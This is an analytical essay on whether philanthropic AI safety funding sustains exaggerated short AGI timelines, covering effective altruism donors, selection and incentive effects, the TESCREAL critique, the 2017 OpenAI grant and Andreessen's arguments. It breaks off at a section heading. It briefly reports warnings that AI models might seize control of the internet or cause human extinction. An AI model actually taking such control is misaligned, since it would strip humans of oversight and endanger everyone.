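# The accusation that AI safety funding sustains exaggerated claims of imminent AGI

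## What the accusation says and how money could affect AGI forecasts

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control over it. A few rich donors have paid for much of the field. Critics charge that the organisations that depend on this money sustain an exaggerated claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is only years away. AGI is AI that can do about the full range of intellectual work that people can do. The critics reason that if AGI were many decades away, the organisations would lose much of the case for their grants, along with the influence that the grants bring.

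David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump on AI, made a blunt version of the accusation in a post on X in November 2025. He argued that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires had spent $1 billion to make them distrust it. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms. His source for the spending was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it, and who traces much of their funding to a small circle of donors.

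Those donors mostly come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Some of its members concluded that existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, should take priority over more immediate problems. They counted rogue AI among these risks, along with pandemics and nuclear war. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says EA has heavily influenced the whole course of the AI safety field.

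The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). Most of its money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had "jumpstarted" AI safety beginning in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT's release.

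The charge comes from two camps that agree on little else. AI ethics scholars study harms that AI does now, such as bias, labour exploitation and the concentration of power, and many of them reject the whole framing of AGI. The philosopher Émile Torres is among the harshest. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls EA a dangerous cult and warns that the AI company Anthropic's stock-market listing will bring the movement billions of dollars more. The other camp, the accelerationists, includes investors, founders and officials such as Sacks, who want faster AI development and little regulation. They tend to suspect that the warnings will hobble the industry, while ethics scholars tend to suspect that they help the AI companies.

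### Near, dangerous, in need of regulation

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are called timelines, and a "short" timeline puts it within a few years. A good forecast gives probabilities by date, such as 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, rather than a single year. Two forecasters who agree about everything the technology will do can still give dates ten years apart if one of them sets a higher bar for AGI. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in the first post of a Substack newsletter that she prefers the phrase "human-level AI" because experts use "AGI" in such different ways. She welcomes the questions that the vaguer phrase raises, such as what the AI is human-level at and how anyone would measure it.

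Whether AGI is near is a separate question from whether it is dangerous, and neither answer settles whether governments should regulate AI. An accelerationist, for example, may expect AGI by 2030 and look forward to it. Many ethics scholars think AGI is a fantasy but still want strict rules because of what AI already does to workers and defendants. Someone could also consistently expect AGI in thirty years, think it could kill everyone, and want safety research to start now.

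Most of the attacks are on the claim that AI is dangerous or on regulation. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) lists three common suspicions about AI companies that warn about their own products: they are hyping the product, distracting the public from present harms, or seeking rules that shut out smaller rivals. Only the first comes close to being about when AGI will arrive, and even that one is mostly about how capable customers believe the product is today.

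Other critics fit the same pattern. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, contrasts talk of apocalypse with the harms of data centres and AI weapons. AlgorithmWatch complains in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that company heads saw the political power of the extinction story and pushed ahead with it. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher, has attacked the EA network at length for its fears and its media tactics, but he does not dispute the idea of AGI itself.

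Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) are among the exceptions, because they dispute the predicted date of AGI. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, they write that the case for fearing a catastrophe rests on an expectation about what AI companies will soon achieve. They call claims of an imminent AGI apocalypse spurious and think the reckless building of ever larger systems is a bigger threat.

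Evidence about AI's danger is therefore little help in estimating when AGI will arrive, even when it includes numbers. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Such a figure is roughly the chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives within the decade multiplied by the chance that it then kills everyone. A 20% chance of arrival and a 50% chance of disaster give 10%, as do an 80% chance of arrival and a 12.5% chance of disaster. We can infer only that the forecaster thinks arrival within the decade is at least as likely as the extinction that depends on it. Axios reports the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% without any date, so we can't infer even a minimum chance of arrival within the decade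 from it.

This is also a problem for the defenders. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that worry about AI extends well beyond the companies, but it does not show when those researchers expect AGI. Sacks's polls measure how people feel about AI, so even proof that donors' money had caused all of Americans' distrust would not settle whether AGI will arrive in 2029.

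### How money and forecasts could be connected

The simplest way money could affect AGI forecasts is through selection. Funders choose people who already hold short timelines, so funded opinion differs from general opinion even though nobody has changed their mind. An invented example shows how large this effect can be. It involves 100 forecasters and a funder who prefers short timelines but does not require them.

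| Expected arrival of AGI | Forecasters | Share the funder backs | Funded forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | 20 | one half | 10 |
| In 5 to 15 years | 30 | one fifth | 6 |
| Later | 50 | one tenth | 5 |
| All | 100 | | 21 |

Of the 21 funded forecasters, 10 (48%) expect AGI within five years, compared with 20% of all 100 forecasters. Half of all forecasters expect it to take more than fifteen years, but only about a quarter of the funded ones do. A reader who meets only funded forecasters will badly misjudge what forecasters think, even though no forecaster has misrepresented their own view. Anyone who knew the three funding rates could correct the distortion by dividing the number of funded forecasters in each group by that group's rate, which would recover the original 20, 30 and 50.

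A funder who thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive soon could still reasonably give most of its grants to people who expect it to. If AGI does arrive soon, others will have less time to do the safety work, so a grant aimed at that case may achieve more than one aimed at a later arrival.

If funders select people who already expect AGI soon, grantees' short timelines should predate their first grant and persist after their last one ends, and successful applicants should already differ from rejected ones when they apply. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", illustrates the pattern.

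Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, objects that Coxon "was an EA before he was a hands-on AI researcher". The evidence includes a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022, though Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip". If all of this is right, Coxon's convictions came before his job, which suggests selection rather than an effect of the job on his beliefs. His financial incentive in 2026 was to stay, since by Alexander's account he probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving. To find out whether the scholarship itself changed his views, one would need to know what he expected before 2022.

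A more serious possibility is an incentive effect, where people state shorter timelines because their grants or careers depend on it. An analyst who checks arguments for late dates more carefully than arguments for early ones will drift towards early dates, even when acting in good faith.

If this were common, people would predict earlier dates for AGI after their funding began and later dates again after they left for other work. They would also predict later dates in anonymous forecasts, or when betting their own money, than in public statements. The cleanest test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with applicants who narrowly missed one. The two groups should be similar before the decision, so selection would be unlikely to explain a gap between their forecasts that opened afterwards.

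Another symptom would be forecasts that always put AGI the same number of years away, whatever happens. Valentine (2025) raised a similar worry from inside the community in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety write. Valentine proposed that the community seriously reconsider its focus on doom if 2028 came and felt basically like 2025, with AGI still "just around the corner".

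The proposal was more about a community's mood than its grants, and a forecast date could slip for other reasons, such as honest error. The condition also looks unlikely to be met. In September 2026, Axios described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy and its ability to hack and to speed up AI research. Forecasters who shortened their timelines over that year had a reason unrelated to their salaries.

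Incentives can also favour late dates, as when an academic fears a reputation for hype. Some of the pressure to conform may be social rather than financial. In 2024 Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community, based on observing its forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings as close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. A community like that could converge on short timelines without any grants. But grants help determine who can afford to take part full-time, so the social and financial explanations are hard to separate.

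Money can also bring forecasts to more people without changing the forecasts themselves. This amplification effect is the easiest to see because audience size can be measured. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on ControlAI, an advocacy group that pays YouTube creators to cover the risks of AI. The videos on the group's own channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million, about 200 times as many, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

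Those figures are not evidence that anyone at ControlAI is insincere, and the campaign is more about AI's dangers than about when AGI will arrive. If funding were amplifying short timelines, they would take up a much larger share of news coverage and congressional briefings than of forecasters' actual opinions, while those opinions stayed the same.

Finally, shorter forecasts may attract money rather than result from it, because donors who come to think AGI is close have a reason to give sooner. Coefficient Giving writes in its own announcement that advances in AI could leave only "a narrow window" for technical and policy safeguards. Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was at first a bit sceptical of the focus on AI. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports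 that he now thinks the early bets have aged well. A funder persuaded by events would say this, but most funders would say the same about their own past grants.

If forecasts drive funding, the forecasts should change first and the money afterwards, and people with no connection to the funders should revise their dates at about the same time as the funded forecasters. But shorter timelines may not lead to more funding. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that, for preventing an AI takeover, direct work matters most if powerful AI is about two years away, while money matters most if it is closer to ten. On that view, a donor whose timeline fell from eight years to two might find less use for grants.

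AI progress could also explain the correlation between safety funding and short timelines. It leads forecasters to expect AGI sooner, and it raises the value of AI companies, whose founders and staff are among the likely donors to AI safety. TNW reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Safety budgets would then grow as timelines shorten, even if neither influenced the other. A chart showing both trends over ten years fits all of these explanations, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

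### What a motive does to the evidence

The accusation often ends by inferring from the funding that worries about AI have no basis in reality. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) spells out this inference in order to criticise it. Johnston grants that the safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. The inference still fails, just as the profits of smoke alarm makers don't show that the fear of fire is baseless. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, made the same point to Roytburg, saying that it is no argument against a risk that some wealthy people think it is serious.

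People's motives affect how much weight their claims deserve. That weight depends on how much more often a group would say "AGI is near" if it were true than if it were false. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 25% chance that AGI is near.

A funded group with a stake in the answer says "near" with probability 0.9 if AGI is near, and with probability 0.6 if it is not. The two ways in which the reader could come to hear "near" have these probabilities:

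- AGI is near and the group says so: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225
- AGI is not near and the group says it is: 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45

The chance that AGI is near, given the statement, is 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.45), or 33%. A disinterested group might be more cautious overall, saying "near" with probability 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it is not. The chance is then 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.15), or 50%. The same statement therefore raises the reader's estimate by 8 percentage points when it comes from the first group and by 25 when it comes from the second.

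Discounting the funded group's statement cannot push the reader's estimate below 25%. If the group would say "near" with probability 0.9 whether or not AGI is near, its statement is not evidence either way, and the estimate stays at 25%. To lower it, the critics need evidence about AI itself, or a statement of "near" from a group that is *less* likely to say so when AGI is near than when it is not.

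The calculation also gives surprising weight to a funded group's announcement when it goes against the group's interest. If the group with the 0.9 and 0.6 probabilities announces that AGI is not near, the reader's estimate drops from 25% to about 8%. The same announcement from the disinterested group would lower it only to about 14%.

If two funded groups independently concluded that AGI is near, the reader's estimate would rise from 25% to 43%. If the second group is only repeating the first, it should rise only to 33%, however many million people watch the video. A reader who counts every repetition as new evidence will end up far too confident, even if every speaker is honest.

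For a real organisation, the disputed number is the 0.6, the probability that it would say AGI was near even if it was not. Nobody can observe this probability directly, but the organisation's record gives some indication of it. A group that has pushed back its predicted dates after disappointing results, while its grants were still at stake, has shown that its answer was not fixed in advance.

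## The ethics scholars' version: one movement behind both the companies and the warnings

In a 2022 WIRED article, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru argued that the EA movement had shaped AI research and helped to start a race to develop harmful systems. EA is better known for warning about AI than for building it, so the charge needs an explanation of how one movement could do both.

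Gebru and Torres offered one in 2024, in a paper for the journal First Monday. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* with a gibe at chief executives who promise that AGI and utopia will come "any day now". TESCREAL is the authors' acronym for seven overlapping schools of thought:

- Transhumanism: the hope that technology will take people beyond their biological limits.
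- Extropianism: an optimistic branch of transhumanism that flourished in the 1990s.
- Singularitarianism: the expectation that machine intelligence will set off runaway technological change.
- Cosmism: the hope that minds, human or artificial, will spread through the universe.
- Rationalism: here, the community around forums such as LessWrong, which tries to improve people's reasoning and worries a good deal about AI.
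- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism: the view that protecting the very long-term future is a central moral priority.

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read the writings of leading figures, gathered investigative reporting on who had funded whom, and drew on histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They concluded that the seven schools share roots in eugenics, many members, and a belief that AGI will bring either paradise or doom.

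The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a related argument for general readers in *The AI Con* (2025). They distinguish "boosters", who promise a benign superintelligence, from "doomers", who warn of a hostile one, but see the two as versions of the same outlook. They argue that both groups ignore the harm AI is doing now and that doomers promote AI safety with "fake scenarios". A review of the book in Scroll.in describes the two groups as sharing an almost religious faith in technology, which leaves the companies in control of where AI goes.

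Put together, the argument has three steps:

1. One movement, with shared ideas and overlapping donors, made AGI a goal and helped to found and finance the companies that pursue it.
2. Warnings that AGI is close and could end humanity advertise those companies' products, because only a very powerful product could be so dangerous.
3. The warnings draw money, public attention and regulators' time away from the harm that AI does now.

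The writer Molly White ties the argument to timelines more directly than most. In *Effective obfuscation*, she observes that effective altruists and their accelerationist rivals both assume that a super-powerful AGI is "just around the corner". White argues that this assumption leaves little room to discuss the people AI already harms.

Gebru and Torres find some of the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes among the movement's members today, including a preoccupation with IQ. If they are right, this could be a good reason to keep those people away from public policy, but neither these attitudes nor the movement's ancestry has any bearing on when AGI will arrive.

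Gebru and Torres also make an engineering objection that doesn't depend on the history. A system meant to perform any task has no defined scope, so nobody can say which tests it should pass before release. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined purposes instead. The objection doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, but it is an argument that trying to build AGI is dangerous, so many safety researchers would accept at least its premise.

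### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-documented link between safety donors and an AGI company is a grant that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made to OpenAI in 2017, when OpenAI was a young nonprofit. According to Good Ventures, the grant provided $30 million in general support over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It knew that most of OpenAI's work at the time went into advancing the state of the art in AI.

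Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Later that year, Open Philanthropy awarded $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that had warned about superintelligent AI for years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017*, 2017). OpenAI's grant was eight times as large. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI's real gain was validation as a safety project, which is close to what Gebru and Torres later called co-opting safety.

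The grant is good evidence that safety money helped an AGI company, but it did not found OpenAI, which had existed since 2015. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter who had reread some of the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky saw an "effectively 0%" chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant. The commenter thought it more likely that OpenAI would have needed new money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier, or that its other donors would have given more. A commenter with this access is probably close to the funder, and so has some reason to play down the grant's importance.

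Another participant objected that a company can start up and still fail, and compared cutting-edge AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with perhaps a 1% chance of a breakthrough each time. On these made-up figures, $30 million buys 30 draws. If OpenAI could have afforded 100 draws without the grant, the extra 30 raised its chance of at least one breakthrough from 63% to 73%. If it could have afforded 1,000, the grant added almost nothing, because a breakthrough was already nearly certain. OpenAI's original funders, who included Elon Musk, had in theory offered up to $1 billion, so how much the grant mattered depends largely on how much of that money OpenAI could actually have obtained.

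Philanthropy now provides a tiny share of OpenAI's funding, whatever effect the grant had in 2017. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) reports that the company raised up to $40 billion in one round in April 2025, more than 1,000 times the size of the grant. Some safety donors also own shares in Anthropic, but commercial investors do not depend on safety charities for the belief that AGI is near.

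More broadly, Gebru and Torres claim that a group of current or former billionaires, namely Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Altman, Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin, Sam Bankman-Fried and Marc Andreessen, have together put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL movements. We can learn little from this total about how much of the money paid for warnings. Belsunces Gonçalves, who shares much of the critics' outlook, counts Thiel, Buterin and Andreessen among the opponents or sceptics of AI regulation, whereas Moskovitz is the main source of money for the largest safety funder.

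Gyauch-Lewis (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the funding in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, arguing that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified their hoarding of wealth. That may explain why some donors gave, but not why donors looking for a justification would choose AGI over other EA causes, such as malaria nets and pandemic prevention.

### Forums, prizes and careers

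The claim that there is one movement looks stronger when it is about people rather than donors. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, appeared in the same special issue of First Monday as the TESCREAL paper. The researchers analysed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting, prize competitions, career advice and research papers to learn how the community forms and maintains itself.

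They concluded that people interested in EA, longtermism and existential risk now form a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who gets reading, a career plan and safety research from this community. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people, and follows online debates about AI. The student then chooses a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a tech company, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

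On this account, career programmes recruit people and place them in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they spread the movement's ideas. Forums let members share and discuss research without waiting for an academic journal. Prize competitions pay for work on questions that the community considers important. Ahmed and colleagues add that in 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency fortune, paid for many projects that strengthened the community and widened its influence.

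The fund collapsed with the FTX exchange that year, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong". If belief in short timelines had depended mainly on that donor's money, we would expect at least some of the fund's grantees to lose interest. The community's persistence is only weak evidence against an incentive effect, because grantees could still hope for money from other funders.

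Studying forums, papers and prizes is a good way to learn how ideas spread, but it can't show that the resulting forecasts are wrong or that money changed them. If essays predicting early AGI keep winning a prize, the judges may favour their own opinion, or those essays may be better argued. To find out, one would need to ask other judges to read the entries without knowing which had won, or wait and score the predictions. Similarly, a career advice programme full of people who expect AGI soon may have persuaded them, or it may have attracted people who already held that view.

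Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to study parallel communities, including AI ethics, in depth, so it is difficult to say which of these habits are specific to AI safety. Ethics scholars also have conferences, friendships and shared assumptions. Mainstream computer science may not be a neutral comparison either. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the special issue's editors believe that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science publications will print.

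Still, the charge of insularity has some support outside the ethics camp. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. An insular community can make the same mistake many times, though it could also be right before everyone else, as its members tend to believe they have been.

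### Whether warnings sell AI

The idea that warnings are advertising draws on a longer history of AI hype. In *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine*, an extract published by Literary Hub, Bender and Hanna describe Cold War researchers who sought military funding by making huge claims with little evidence and changing the standards for success. They see the same practices among today's boosters, who mainly want higher market valuations.

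Some critics go further and treat AGI itself as a marketing term. Companies may have found the term useful, but they did not invent it to raise money, since it is older than the companies that now use it. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* dates it to 1997, when people used it to contrast general intelligence with "expert systems", programs that followed fixed rules in a narrow field.

Belsunces Gonçalves gives the most detailed account of how forecasts could attract investment. Ordinary hype fades when a particular product disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, so nobody can check it now and investors can go on believing it for years. A vague definition of AGI makes the promise even harder to check. Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly agreed to define AGI by earnings rather than intelligence, counting it as achieved once it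 had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

According to Belsunces Gonçalves, shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, and keep attention on an "ever-receding technological horizon". The paper is theoretical and relies on public statements, some of which point the other way. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, which was 17 years away. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, said in 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030. If AGI had still seemed 17 years away, he would have said about 2042. Two remarks are a small sample, though both are dated and can be checked.

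Companies can also promote AGI without frightening anyone. Barkett's *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compares two essays from late 2024, one by Altman, who runs OpenAI, and one by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Altman promises prosperity, and Amodei imagines the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Barkett finds the same four rhetorical moves in both essays. The writers deny being prophets but still prophesy, present AGI as the next stage of history, place their admissions of risk within an optimistic story, and imply that a good outcome depends on their own companies. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading can't establish whether the essays persuaded anyone.

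This is a more plausible account of AGI marketing than the claim that companies use fear to sell their products. If frightening people sold software, the rest of the industry would presumably do it too. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and in 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and also says he isn't worried.

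Alexander has two better replies to the suspicion that the warnings are a sales pitch. One is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. In a 62-page debate with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when he did not work in tech, Amodei discussed the risk that superintelligence could destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he spoke publicly about his fear of an arms race between AI developers. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that AI labs might form a coalition and coordinate with an international body like NATO. By Hedley's account, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

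The worry is much older than EA. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that the "dominance of the machine" would come nearer as machines became more capable. Wiener had no AI company to promote, and EA began about half a century later.

Alexander also replies that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of researchers, as well as Hinton and Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023. He calls both men unaffiliated, though Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. Alexander adds former insiders such as Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity.

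These replies are convincing against the idea that companies invented the danger to sell products. They are much weaker against the claim that one movement produced both the companies and the warnings, and Amodei's early record even supports that claim. In 2013 he was debating strategy with the co-founder of MIRI, one of the movement's central institutions, and he went on to run one of the leading AGI companies. Christiano and Kokotajlo both founded nonprofits after leaving OpenAI. They no longer have a company's motive to exaggerate, but a critic who suspects that donors reward alarm could make the same accusation against their nonprofits. Hinton, Bengio and Wiener are harder to fit into that story.

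A sincere warning could still work as advertising. A customer who hears that an AI system might take over the internet may conclude that it must be good at accounting, whether or not the speaker is honest. Alexander's evidence is about motives, so it doesn't rule this out. Testing it would require measuring whether investment or sales rise after warnings, apart from the effect of new products.

Altman's record is the most awkward for both sides. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, when OpenAI was a commercial success, he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct. A cynic would say that fear appealed to the donors of a safety-minded nonprofit and optimism appealed to investors, but Altman may simply have changed his mind. Either way, if warnings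 were the best way to sell AI to businesses, we would expect the opposite change.

More recent suspicion concerns whether companies act on what they say. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within a year, and perhaps in as little as six months, AI models might be able to seize control of the whole internet. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, calls Amodei's proposed remedies relatively toothless and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is reining in its own development. That is a fair reason to doubt the company's resolve, but weaker evidence against the forecast, because someone who sincerely expected powerful AI soon might keep building for fear that less careful rivals would win an arms race.

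### Where attention and money go

Alexander's replies barely address the claim that warnings crowd out attention to present harms. He mentions the theory that companies want to distract the public, but his evidence is about whether the speakers mean what they say. Sincere warnings can take up as much newspaper space and ministers' time as cynical ones. Warnings from Hinton and Bengio may even take up more, because journalists and politicians have better reason to trust them.

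AlgorithmWatch compares AI companies with the tobacco industry to argue that talk of future risks distracts from current ones. In December 1953, cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss scientific findings that might lead to regulation. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than fight the findings directly, and "more research is needed" became an industry mantra. AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives point to enormous future risks instead of casting doubt on current ones, a new approach that not even the nuclear industry tried.

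The comparison rests mainly on timing. A US government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed AI risks without mentioning societal collapse. In March 2023, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, which none of them observed. At the time, the EU was negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with problems such as discrimination. By September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was repeating the language of extinction risk and praising the companies' voluntary rules. AlgorithmWatch says that a few months later she pushed to weaken much of the act.

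This sequence of events is suggestive, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave officials reason to reconsider what AI could do, whether or not any executive wanted to distract them. Any distraction also did not stop the EU from adopting the AI Act in 2024. Tobacco is also an awkward precedent because cigarette companies played down a danger that independent scientists had found, whereas AI companies are publicising one that many independent scientists also fear. AlgorithmWatch itself thinks it unlikely that the executives agreed on a secret plan.

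Academic critics make a similar case without alleging a conspiracy. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) review the assumptions behind existential-risk arguments and conclude that speculating about the worst possible outcomes hampers regulation of AI's existing harms. They want regulators to look at how AI fits into institutions and society. De et al. (2026) describe safety as a "strategic discourse" that well-resourced actors shape, thereby influencing public understanding and regulators' agendas. Bender and Hanna add climate change to the neglected problems. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they say that people concerned with humanity's future should be building political will to decarbonise. Instead, Bender and Hanna see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models".

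If Moskovitz and Tuna had never funded AI safety, their money would probably have gone to other causes that effective altruists favour, such as global health or preventing pandemics. Little of it would have paid for ethics research such as audits of hiring software. So even enormous safety grants could take little money from ethics research. Ethics research would lose more if general-purpose foundations or governments had a fixed budget for "AI risk" and moved it from ethics to safety.

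Attention is scarcer, since a legislator has only so many hours for AI, and the critics' argument is stronger here. But while alarm about AGI can use up some of those hours, it can also lead legislators to spend more time on AI. In May 2023 Altman warned a US Senate hearing about the dangers of AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, testifying beside him, said that "we're not that close" to AGI, despite the media hype. Belsunces Gonçalves reports that both men, along with a witness from IBM, set out their own approaches to regulation. A senator could have come away doubting that AGI was close and still wanting new rules.

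Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted a May 2026 episode of their podcast to a panel on AI's existential threat hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. In the episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, they treated the panel as another step in his descent into "doomerism". Whether the panel displaced other work depends on how Sanders and his staff would otherwise have spent the time. Counting his bills, hearings and speeches on AI and workers before and after he took up extinction risk would help answer that.

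## The investors' version, from a 2023 essay to the White House attacks of 2026

Much of what the Trump administration said about AI safety in 2026 had already appeared in a June 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) called AI quite possibly the best thing civilization has ever created, and the public debate about it a moral panic. The essay was published by his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington.

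### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen took his central argument from the economist Bruce Yandle, who coined the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 for an unspoken alliance. Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drink was ruining society. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from the same bans because their legal competitors had to close. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists in public. The theory predicts that a rule is more likely to pass when it has both kinds of supporters, but it doesn't address whether alcohol is harmful.

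In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity's existence. The bootleggers are chief executives of AI companies, who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. He expects the bootleggers to win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers hoped would deal with banks "too big to fail". The same banks are now much larger, though that alone doesn't show the act made them grow.

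He then stretches the second role to cover anyone who receives a salary or a grant to foster panic about AI. His list of people "paid to be doomers" includes AI safety experts, risk researchers and AI ethicists. Colleagues of the ethicists make the rival version of the accusation.

The theory fits these people less well than it fits chief executives. A bootlegger makes money once the ban is in force, whereas a safety charity raises money while the danger looks serious and unsolved, so strict rules that worked might shrink its budget. If grants distort the charity's judgment, they would encourage it to prolong the alarm rather than to seek any particular law.

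The claim about chief executives is easier to check, because if it is right, the heads of leading AI companies should be pushing for regulation. Some are, but Greg Brockman of OpenAI joined Andreessen's firm in funding Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe its aim as discouraging AI regulation. AI investors have money at stake in whether AI is regulated, so Andreessen's suspicion of interested parties applies to his firm too.

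To his credit, Andreessen says that attacking people's motives isn't enough, and he answers the extinction argument directly. He argues that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, so thinking it could decide to kill us is a category error. He also complains that those who fear it offer no testable hypothesis. He turns to motives only after making these arguments, and compares the people who fear AI to an apocalyptic cult with wealthy donors.

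None of this is about when AGI will arrive, and a reader could accept the whole essay and still expect AGI within five years. A dated forecast can be tested by waiting for the date. Andreessen expects AI to "accelerate very quickly from here – if we let it", and when he discusses jobs he works through a case in which machines replace all existing human labour.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

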